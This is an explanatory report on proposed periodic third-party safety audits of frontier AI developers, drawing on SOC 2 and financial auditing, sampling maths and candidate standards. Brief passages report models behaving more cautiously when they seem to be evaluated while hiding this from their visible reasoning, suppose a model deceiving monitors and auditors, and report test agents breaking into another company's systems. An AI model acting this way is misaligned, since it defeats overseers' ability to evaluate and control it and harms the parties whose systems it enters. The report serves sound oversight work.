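# Periodic Third-Party Safety Audits of AI Developers

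## What is a periodic safety audit of an AI developer?

A periodic safety audit of an AI developer is a recurring examination, by an independent outside body, of how the company manages the dangers its AI systems pose. The auditor compares the company's conduct with written requirements, tests a selection of its safeguards over several months, and signs a conclusion for people outside the company. The idea comes from the annual audit of companies' financial statements and from SOC 2 Type 2 examinations, in which examiners check whether a firm that handles other businesses' data kept its security measures running throughout a period. For AI, such audits are still largely a proposal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that audits as they define them did not yet exist as of December 2025, though a growing number of outside bodies were testing AI models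 in narrower ways.

### Terms

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence and states a conclusion on whether claims are accurate or standards are met. The auditor judges the evidence against written requirements called criteria. Much of the evidence concerns controls, which are procedures or technical mechanisms meant to prevent, detect or correct specified failures. For example, a company might require two managers to approve any copying of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and that a thief could use to run it). That rule is a control, and the requirement that the company have and follow such a rule is a criterion.

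In these proposals, a third-party auditor is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. It audits frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest current capability. Brundage and colleagues set the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Lawmakers have used other criteria, and some of the measures Lawfare discusses apply only to companies with $500 million or more in annual revenue.

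Frontier developers commonly publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it then applies. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company follows its framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explores having an independent reviewer check. This is about the simplest safety audit possible, since the company has already written the criteria. That also limits the audit, because a company with a weak framework could pass.

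### How an audit differs from other kinds of scrutiny

People often use "audit" loosely for any outside look at an AI system, including an evaluation, which measures what a system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and report that it solved sixty, without judging the company. An auditor could use that result as evidence, but would also want to know whether the company tested the same version that it released, and how its managers responded to the result.

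In a red-team exercise, skilled people attack a system on purpose. They choose how to attack, because they are looking for failures that nobody listed in advance. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but attackers may fail only because they ran out of time. The red team does not judge the company against criteria. Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to include such attacks in their work, because small weaknesses can combine into serious ones, and a checklist will not reveal this.

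Unlike a private auditor, a government inspector acts for the state and can use legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit this testing with finding problems that developers then fixed, but they would still leave most auditing to private bodies. They argue that government agencies struggle to recruit and keep specialists and to adapt as quickly as the models change, and that a society is safer if oversight does not rest with a single institution. They would have governments set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and penalise negligent work, much as governments do in financial auditing.

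Another approach is self-assessment by the developer's own staff, who know the systems best. But the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also loses time and money if it waits. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also describe groupthink, in which colleagues who share the same assumptions stop voicing doubts.

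### The problem of confidential evidence

The developer holds the evidence, so outsiders mostly cannot check its self-assessment, which makes self-assessment a bigger problem. Those who need to rely on the developer's claims include businesses choosing a model, insurers, investors, lawmakers, and members of the public who may never use the product but could be harmed if it fails.

Publishing everything would be unwise. A company that published exactly how its filter for questions about weapons works would help people get round it, and details of training are commercially valuable. Some models run only inside the company, where no customer can test them. Developers also choose what they publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admitting that although the company's model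 cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The developer gives an auditor access to its confidential records, and the auditor tells those who rely on the developer's claims whether the claims are accurate. Readers of the report no longer have to trust the developer's account of itself, but they have to trust the auditor's competence and independence. Most disputes about how to design an audit regime stem from this shift in trust.

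### The basic proposal

The auditor and the developer start from written criteria, specific enough that two competent auditors would look for the same evidence. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* require the provider to undergo an independent assessment at least once a year. Under the guidelines, the auditor checks this by obtaining the reports of earlier outside audits and confirming that their scope included the environments in which the company trains its models.

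Testing comes next, and it has to cover a period of time. In a one-day visit, an auditor can see that a rule exists and looks sensible, but checking whether staff obeyed it from January to June takes records from across those months.

The auditor then signs a conclusion. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is a small-scale example of the format. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and here an auditor examined the security of a software platform that METR runs. The document opens with the independent auditor's report, then gives a formal assertion from METR's management and a description of the platform. It addresses only the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025, so a periodic audit would have to cover more.

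Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report, while the public receives a shortened or redacted version that still states the scope, conclusion and reasoning. Who decides on the redactions is contested. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, proposes a workable division of roles. The company may correct factual errors and point out details that would be dangerous to release, but the auditor keeps control of the technical conclusion, and the public version states that something is missing and why.

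Finally, the auditor repeats the audit, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic examinations with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and with automated monitoring in between.

An audit of this kind could cover four areas. The first is internal controls, such as the rule about copying weights. The auditor takes the list of copies made in the past six months, selects some, and checks whether each has both approvals. The second is training and deployment. If a company promises to test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor can compare the date and model version in the test record with those of the release.

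The other two areas concern models in use. Output monitoring means reviewing what deployed or internally used models produce and do, to detect misuse or unintended behaviour. A company might promise that staff will read every serious alert within a day. The auditor would then pick alerts from the log and check who read each one, when, and with what result. Inference-time moderation uses filters to block or change requests and responses while a model is running. The auditor could send prohibited requests to the live product to see whether the filters still stop them after the latest update.

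### AVERI and the general case for audits

The organisation most closely associated with the proposal is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that launched in January 2026. Its founding director, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for seven years until October 2024. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing, since nobody forces them to do any. AVERI had by then raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. It develops standards and tools, plans pilot projects with companies, and argues for policies that would create demand for auditors, but it does not intend to sell audits itself.

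AVERI argues that AI needs outside auditing however dangerous it turns out to be. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage reasons that if AI is an ordinary technology like electricity, it should be treated like one, and whole industries grew up to test electrical products and secure online payments. If AI is more dangerous than that, he argues, it makes no sense to give it less outside scrutiny than ordinary technologies. He illustrates the gap with a chart of scores that AI systems gave to different technologies, and sensibly warns readers not to take its details too seriously. The comparison is more persuasive in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which draws on the histories of aviation, medicines and food safety. Several of those industries got strict outside checks only after people had died, and AVERI hopes to have auditors in place before AI causes deaths.

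Brundage and colleagues expect audits to bring two kinds of benefit. The first is safer practice. Auditors bring a fresh eye, do not share the company's interest in a quick launch, and can carry good methods between developers if they work with several. The second is commercial. A hospital or bank that wants to use a model could rely on one shared audit instead of investigating for itself or taking the developer's word, as it must today. Insurers could price a risk that some of them now exclude from their policies. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, large customers and investors might therefore push developers into audits even without a law. Some supporters of this forecast have an interest in it. One of AVERI's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes AI standards and wants someone to check compliance with them. Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's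 money.

### Why support grew in 2026

During 2026 the leading developers endorsed outside checks, at least in principle. In June Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the transparency laws his company had backed were no longer enough and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Also in July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he wanted to slow the frontier down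 because of that intrusion and AI's growing part in building its own successors. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, and the White House Accord that developers signed later in September pointed in a similar direction. When OpenAI set out its programme in November, safety researchers complained that the access was much narrower than Altman had pledged, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

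Embedded evaluators differ from periodic auditors. They work inside the company and may notice problems that no criterion covers, but they need not issue a signed conclusion against a fixed standard. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists "testing and auditing" and embedded evaluators as separate elements of the legislation he would like to see. The two roles still overlap in purpose. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, which is close to what an auditor of controls does.

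### The main objection

An auditor can truthfully certify that a company follows all its own procedures even when those procedures don't address the danger. Readers may then conclude that the company's systems are safe, although nobody has established that.

Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from a sound examination of one part. An auditor might find the public chatbot well guarded while staff use an internal model with broader permissions. Or the company might protect its public product but leave the servers that hold the weights exposed, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. They therefore propose auditing the whole organisation, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

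A broader scope does not help if the model behaves differently when it is being examined. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the user, and that the field does not know how to solve the problem.

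Some critics doubt that good procedures are enough, even when they are thoroughly checked. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he disputes Amodei's assumption that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. If he is right, even a thorough audit that finds no fault could leave the public no safer. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, holds that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up. She also points out, in a paper she co-wrote, that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks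 and may miss harms to civil rights.

Advocates can concede much of this and still argue that an auditor can find out whether a company really has a safeguard and keeps it switched on. People who argue over whether the safeguard is strong enough need to know this first. The auditor cannot supply the standard for what is safe enough, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. They also describe a long-standing problem in financial auditing called the "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean report as a guarantee against fraud, although the accountants who signed it promised much less.

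## How do SOC 2 Type 2 and financial audits work?

Accountants carry out both SOC 2 Type 2 examinations and financial audits, the two models for AI safety audits. They write SOC 2 Type 2 reports mainly for a service company's customers, and financial audit reports mainly for investors and lenders.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says that only a licensed accountant may sign a SOC 2 report and that the report gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. She stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. Two companies' reports may cover different things, so a customer learns little from a SOC 2 badge and has to read the report.

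### Preparing for a SOC 2 examination

The company first writes a description of the system that the auditor will examine. The AICPA has nine criteria for this description. According to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), two of them, which were new at the time, require the company to disclose its main commitments to customers and its system incidents. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet would describe the servers that run the model, the staff who look after them, and promises such as keeping customers' prompts confidential. It might leave out the computers it uses to train its next model, because a SOC 2 examination generally covers the systems that provide a service and not the whole company, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

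Next, the company chooses its criteria. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) covers the five categories named in its title, and a company may pick one or several. The security criteria apply in every category, and each of the other four adds some of its own. All the criteria are broad. For example, the change management criteria cover how a company makes changes through a controlled process and prevents unauthorised ones, but the company decides how to do this. The developer in the example requires two managers to approve every release to the live service. The AICPA also supplies "points of focus" to help interpret the criteria, though the auditor does not have to check each one. It revised its guidance in 2022 but did not change the criteria, according to Crowe's *Impact of AICPA SOC 2 updates*.

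For many of the criteria, the auditor assesses only whether the controls meet the company's own objectives. In SOC 2, these objectives are the company's commitments to customers and the requirements of the system. The AICPA states, for example, that the availability category does not set a minimum level of performance. A company that promises to keep its service running 95% of the time and one that promises 99.9% could therefore both receive a clean report.

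In a Type 2 examination, management then signs a written assertion that the description shows the system as it was during the period, that the controls were designed well enough to meet the company's commitments, and that they worked throughout. Managers need a reasonable basis for these claims, and hiring an auditor does not give them one. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) gives the example of an imaginary day care centre that advertises more staff per child than the law requires. Customers and regulators ask for proof, but the centre has no process that would let its managers vouch for the claim. Its accountant therefore cannot examine their assertion, and instead carries out agreed checks and reports what she finds. An AI developer would have the same problem if it promised that staff read every serious alert within a day but did not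 record when they read each one.

Managers might also refuse to sign the assertion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and under its archived standard *AT Section 501*, the auditor should normally withdraw if managers refuse. If the law requires the examination, the auditor instead reports that no opinion is possible, or gives a negative one if the evidence supports it. Without that exception, an AI developer could escape a compulsory audit by declining to sign. AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) introduced examinations in which the auditor measures the subject directly and needs no assertion from management. But accountants cannot use a direct examination to report on compliance with regulations, so it may not suit audits that an AI law requires.

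The company and the auditor also agree on the period a Type 2 examination covers, often six or twelve months. A Type 1 examination covers the description and design of the controls on a single date. The AICPA specifies that a Type 1 report includes no opinion on whether the controls worked and no detailed account of tests. For example, a Type 1 auditor could confirm on 30 June that the developer's software blocks any release without two approvals, but might never learn that engineers had switched the block off for two weeks in March.

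### Testing the controls

Varsity Tutors' *Tests of Controls*, a guide for students, lists four kinds of test. In an inquiry, the auditor asks a manager how approvals work. This is never enough alone, because the manager may be mistaken or may describe the official procedure instead of what people do. In an observation, the auditor watches an engineer submit a release, but people tend to follow the rules when watched. In an inspection, the auditor reads records, such as the approval log for a release in February. In a re-performance, the auditor independently repeats the control or test. The auditor might try to push a harmless change through with a single approval, or take the evidence a manager had in February and repeat the manager's check. Inspection and re-performance take the most time, and Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* cautions that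 rushed examiners may rely too heavily on inquiry.

An exception is a tested instance in which the control did not operate as described, and the auditor lists exceptions in the report. One exception does not necessarily prevent a clean opinion. If a software release lacks a required approval, for example, the auditor finds out why, may test more releases, and considers whether another control would have caught a faulty release. A report with a clean opinion may still list several exceptions, so readers who look only at the opinion can miss useful information.

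The auditor then gives an opinion on management's three claims. If all is well, the opinion is unqualified, or "clean". In a qualified opinion, the auditor reports that everything is in order except for a stated matter. PCAOB's *AS 3105* defines the same term for financial audits. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the problems are too serious and widespread to be treated as an exception. An auditor who could not get enough evidence may disclaim, which means giving no opinion. The AICPA's guide to SOC 2 includes a model report for this situation, *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

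An auditor's opinion on managers' assertions can mislead readers. If managers admit that a control failed, an auditor could truthfully call their statement accurate, and a hurried reader would see only the clean opinion. CPA Academy explains that, under the AICPA's rules, an auditor who gives a qualified or adverse opinion should therefore give it on the subject of the audit itself, not on the managers' statement about it, even if they have already admitted the problem. Audits of AI developers would need a similar rule, because a developer may openly admit that a safeguard does not work.

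All these opinions aim at reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty. Accountants also offer cheaper services. In a review, they do less work and give limited assurance, stating only whether they became aware of anything that needs correcting. When they carry out agreed-upon procedures, as in the day care case, they report the findings and give no assurance. An outside evaluator who runs an agreed set of tests on a model and reports the scores does something similar.

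### Subcontractors

AI developers commonly rent computers from cloud companies, whose staff guard the buildings and maintain the machines. The developer can include these subcontractors in the examination (the "inclusive" method) or leave their controls out of scope (the "carve-out" method). Under the inclusive method, the subcontractor's managers also sign an assertion. According to Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports*, a carve-out may be appropriate if the subcontractor already has a SOC report that the developer can read, or if it will not commit to taking part. A cloud company could therefore stay out of the examination even though its machines store a model's weights. A careful customer would then have to ask for the cloud company's report too, and check that it covers the same months and services.

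The AICPA also offers the SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which is closer than SOC 2 to the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditor generally looks at an entire organisation's programme for managing security risks. Management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that subcontractors run. The report is suitable for general readers, whereas a SOC 2 report is only for the company and others who know enough about the system to understand it. But SOC for Cybersecurity does not cover how an AI model behaves.

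### Sampling and rare failures

A developer that updates its service several times a day may approve hundreds of releases in six months. Auditors cannot always test every instance of a control, according to the audit firm Linford & Co, so they test a sample. In an earlier version of its sampling standard, the PCAOB told auditors to choose the sample size by considering the failure rate they can tolerate, the failure rate they expect, and how much risk of overrating the control they will accept.

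Suppose the release-approval control ran 400 times and the auditor picks 25 releases at random. If staff skipped the approval for 10% of releases, each pick has a 90% chance of looking fine. The chance that all 25 look fine is 0.9^25, or about 7%, so the auditor will probably notice the problem. If staff skipped it for 2% of releases, the chance is 0.98^25, or about 60%, and the auditor will more often than not see a perfect record. (The exact chances are slightly lower, because the auditor does not pick the same release twice.)

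| True failure rate | Chance that a sample of 25 shows no failure | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 2% | 60% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

After 25 clean results, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 11%. That is good enough for many business controls. If a shop's staff forget to file one refund form in fifty, the shop loses little and will probably find the mistake later.

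Some failures at an AI developer could do far more harm than those a SOC 2 or financial audit typically looks for. A company might follow a safety rule for 399 releases and skip it for one, a model that then helps someone build a weapon. If an auditor samples 25 of the 400 releases, the chance of including that one is about 6%, so the auditor could do everything correctly and still sign a clean opinion.

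The auditor can improve these odds. If the company keeps electronic records, a program can compare all 400 releases with the approval log, without sampling. The auditor can also examine every release of a new model and sample only the routine updates. Both methods find missing approvals, but neither shows whether the managers had good reason to approve a release. Even a complete record covers only past requests, so a filter that stopped every harmful request on record may still fail against a new kind of attack.

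### Materiality and audit risk

Financial auditors look for material misstatements rather than every mistake. Thomson Reuters' *Audit and attest report changes* defines misstatements, including omissions, as material if they would probably influence the judgement of a reasonable reader of the accounts, either alone or together. Auditors often begin with a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit before tax. For a company with a profit of $100 million, that threshold would be $5 million, so an error of $50,000 would be trivial and one of $10 million would be material. Two errors of $3 million in the same direction would together pass the threshold.

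To decide how much testing to do, auditors use a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it.

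Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. She puts inherent risk at 80%, because the company has complicated contracts, and control risk at 50%. The product of these is 40%, so detection risk can be at most 5% divided by 40%, or 12.5%. If she then learns that the controls do not work at all, control risk rises to 100%, and she must lower detection risk to 6.25% by testing more transactions or finding better evidence.

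This calculation can go wrong if a sample happens to make a control look better than it is, which PCAOB's *AS 2315* calls the risk of assessing control risk too low. If the auditor concludes from 25 clean results that control risk is only 20%, she will accept a detection risk of about 31% and do less testing of her own. But if control risk is really 50%, her audit risk is 12.5%, more than twice what she intended.

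The percentages are judgements, and many auditors just write "high" or "low". A safety auditor could use the same reasoning to put the most work where the danger is greatest and the company's own checks are weakest. Putting numbers on the risks would be harder, because nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the inherent risk. The auditor also has to estimate each risk assuming the earlier safeguards have failed, which is difficult if one cause can defeat several safeguards at once. For example, a model that can deceive its developer's monitors may also be able to deceive the auditor's tests.

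### Fraud and the separate opinion on controls

A misstatement may result from error or fraud, and the auditor seeks reasonable assurance about both. Fraud is harder to find because the person responsible may hide it. A clerk who types the wrong figure leaves a mismatch between two records, but a manager who invents a sale may also forge the contract and persuade a friendly customer to confirm it. Similarly, with the release approvals, an engineer who skips one leaves a gap in the log, but a forged approval looks like a real one, so checking a larger sample of the log would not help. The auditor would have to ask the managers whether they gave the approval, or compare the log with a record that the engineer could not alter.

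After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditors of larger listed companies to give an opinion on those controls, separate from their opinion on the accounts. AICPA (2019), a standard for this kind of work, defines it as an audit of both the design and the operating effectiveness of the controls. Auditors also carry out walkthroughs, in which they follow a transaction from its start to its entry in the accounts. Walkthroughs already appear in a 2004 standard published by the SEC, the US securities regulator.

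The most serious finding is a material weakness, a deficiency in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going unnoticed. A single material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are correct. The auditor may have found and corrected the errors, or the weakness may happen not to have caused any. Investors learn that this year's figures are reliable but that next year's might not be.

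That separation would be useful for AI, because a developer may go a year without a serious accident even though its safeguards are poor, and an auditor who looked only at results would have nothing to report. The timing of the 404(b) opinion is less suitable, because the opinion describes controls as they stand at the end of the financial year. A company that fixes a weakness in the autumn, early enough for the auditor to test the fix, can receive a clean year-end opinion. With AI, the weakness might already have caused harm in the spring, so SOC 2 Type 2, which covers the whole period, is the better model.

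### What AI developers' SOC 2 reports cover

OpenAI and Anthropic tell business customers that they have SOC 2 Type 2 reports. The reports are confidential, but the AICPA's criteria show what they can contain. A bank that reads one can learn whether the developer restricts access to customers' data, removes the accounts of staff who leave, controls changes to its software and responds to security incidents. The security category also covers theft of information, so the auditor may have tested some of the controls that protect model weights if the system description includes the machines that hold them. The report is reliable only if the accountant did the work properly. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports the AICPA's concern about firms that use identical risk assessments and sample sizes for different clients.

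A developer could receive a clean SOC 2 report without having a safety framework. The SOC 2 criteria do not require the developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to hold back a model that could. They also do not cover whether the model deceives its users or whether staff can use an unreleased model without supervision.

Some accountants think SOC 2 could cover more of this. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, suggests using the processing integrity category, which covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately, promptly and with proper authorisation. A company could include controls for testing models before deployment, recording each new version and monitoring outputs for errors. These controls would help a hospital worried about wrong answers. They would help less against misuse, because a correct and prompt answer to a question about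 nerve agents might pass as good processing unless the company had promised to block such requests. Baker Tilly acknowledges that the AICPA has not formally added any AI framework to SOC 2.

A developer might try to have its safety framework examined as one of its commitments, since the AICPA counts public statements to customers as commitments. But the auditor would evaluate only the controls relevant to the five categories. Accountants also generally do not use the SOC 2 criteria to report on compliance with laws, so a regulator could not treat a SOC 2 report as evidence that a developer obeys an AI statute.

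### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of this process would also work at an AI developer. The company can describe its controls, its managers can vouch for them in writing, and an auditor can inspect logs and repeat tests for model releases as they would for payments. The auditor would see sensitive information, but Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show such information to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers (hackers hired to attack a company's own systems) under strict terms.

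However, the accounting profession changes its rules slowly. In February 2026, the AICPA proposed revisions to its general standards for examinations, which would apply to work that begins in or after June 2029 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026). AI developers will probably have replaced their models several times by then.

Financial auditors can also check a company's records against those of outsiders. If the company claims to have $20 million in the bank, the auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance. A safety auditor can sometimes do the same, for instance by asking a cloud provider how much computing power the developer used. But no outsider holds a record of how dangerous a model is, so the auditor has to rely on tests whose meaning experts dispute.

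The most important difference between financial and safety audits is that safety failures have no common unit of measurement. A financial auditor can add up errors from different departments and compare the total with the company's profit. A safety auditor who finds that staff skipped two tests for biological risks, left forty alerts unread and gave one contractor too much access cannot add these failures together. The skipped tests might be harmless, or they might matter more than everything else in the report. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to give a clean opinion, unless the criteria already specify which failures rule one out.

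## What standards would developers be audited against, and how are they revised?

Auditors can only be as strict as their criteria, and no set of criteria for frontier developers is generally accepted. An auditor could use a developer's own safety framework, the European Union's code of practice, or one of several private standards. Most of these let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. They also go out of date quickly, and sometimes the company under audit updates them itself.

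### What makes a criterion auditable

Under the AICPA's rules, an accountant may take on an examination only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A relevant criterion bears on what readers need to know. Someone worried about biological weapons, for example, would learn little from the share of staff who have finished a safety course. An objective criterion is free from bias, so a company could not count only the attacks it already knew how to stop. A measurable criterion lets two competent auditors reach reasonably similar results. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change a reader's decision, such as the models that only staff use.

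Published safety frameworks often contain commitments that are hard to measure. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, Anthropic promises to maintain "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These classifiers are AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers.

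An auditor could not test this promise as it stands. A "robust" filter might be one that blocks a large share of attacks, one that takes an expert many hours to defeat, or one whose failures give away little. A new filter could block more attacks than the old one and still give away more when it fails. The promise also leaves open which products need the filter, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from it. A testable version might read:

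> Every version of the filter that ran on a public product during the audit period let through no more attacks than the initial Constitutional Classifiers did in the same test. People outside the team that built the filter chose at least 2,000 attacks for the test, including methods that first appeared in the previous three months. The company ran the test before each change to the filter went live. It kept a list of every account exempt from the filter, naming who approved each exemption.

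Even this version needs a margin for chance. Suppose the old filter lets through an average of 90 attacks in 2,000, or 4.5%. An equally good filter will usually let through between about 72 and 108, depending on which attacks the testers choose. If the auditor fails any filter that lets through more than 90, an equally good one will fail almost half the time. If the auditor allows up to 108, a worse filter that lets through 5.5% of attacks will pass more than 40% of the time. A test with 20,000 attacks would distinguish the worse filter from the equally good one much more reliably, but it would cost more. The criterion has to set the size of the test and the margin in advance, or the company and the auditor will argue about both after they see the result.

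The old filter is also an awkward baseline because it was not designed for attacks invented later. A new filter could perform as well as the old one against those attacks and still be poor. A fixed limit on successful attacks would help, though the right limit depends on how hard the attacks are to block.

A developer's safety framework contains dozens of promises. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, describes three ways to make a promise checkable. One is for the reviewer to grade each promise as the company wrote it, which is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow but leaves much to interpretation.

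Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can translate the promises into controls. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Five controls support the objective, including two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and marks each one "yes" or "no".

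The remaining option is to grade the maturity of the company's processes from 1 to 5. Homewood and colleagues apply this to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting. At level 3, the usual target, it forecasts consistently and its managers use the results. But in this example the company does not have to track the accuracy of its forecasts until level 4, so it could meet the target even if its forecasts were consistently wrong.

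Whichever method the reviewer uses, it works better if the company has made firm promises. Homewood and colleagues point to a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions. An auditor could never find a breach of that wording. They suggest that companies instead specify the conditions under which they will consult experts.

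### Compliance and adequacy

Even a testable framework may be too weak. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to reduce the risks. In their example, all five controls could be in place and the safety case could still be wrong, because the people at the quarterly review might miss the threat that matters.

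An audit of compliance alone can also reward companies for promising little. Suppose Developer A promises to test its models for biological risks once a year and does so, while Developer B promises monthly tests and misses two. The auditor reports no exceptions at A and two at B, although B tested ten times as often. B's managers would then have a reason to promise less next year.

Anthropic separates the two kinds of review. It has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, which "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside experts may also review its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. These experts judge the company's reasoning and state any disagreement with its key claims. Anthropic's policy requires this expert review only if a model crosses a threshold for automating AI research and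 the public version of the report omits information important to judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, asks for it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a review of substance can add to a check of procedures. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor who checked only procedures could have confirmed that Anthropic published its report and disclosed its redactions, but would not have raised that disagreement.

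There is still a good case for starting with compliance, because reviewers can check it now without settling disputes about how dangerous AI is. An auditor who judges adequacy may only add another contested opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also compare companies with regulations and the industry's best practices. That would give the auditor a standard that the company did not write, although it would help little if the whole industry were careless. Separate opinions on compliance and adequacy would probably serve readers best, because a single "pass" does not show whether the company kept strict promises or lax ones.

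### The candidate standards

The main candidates differ in what they demand and in who controls them.

| Standard | What it demands | What the developer still decides | Who revises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Keeping the promises the company has published | Most of the content, within the law | The company |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Assessing named dangers, adding safeguards, and reporting to the EU's AI Office | How much risk is acceptable, with reasons | The AI Office, with outside experts and industry |
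| ISO/IEC 42001 | Running a management system for AI, with policies, risk assessments and internal audits | Its objectives and its tolerance for risk | National standards bodies, through ISO and IEC |
| AI Controls Matrix | Operating controls in areas such as model development, security and filtering | How strict many of the controls are | The Cloud Security Alliance |
| AIUC-1 | Putting safeguards on an AI agent and having outsiders test it | Which agents to submit | The AI Underwriting Company |

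The EU code comes closest to a public standard for frontier developers. Companies that sign its July 2025 safety chapter agree to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An auditor could therefore object if a signatory ignored one of them, whereas a company that writes its own voluntary framework can leave one out. But each signatory still sets and justifies its own limit of acceptable risk.

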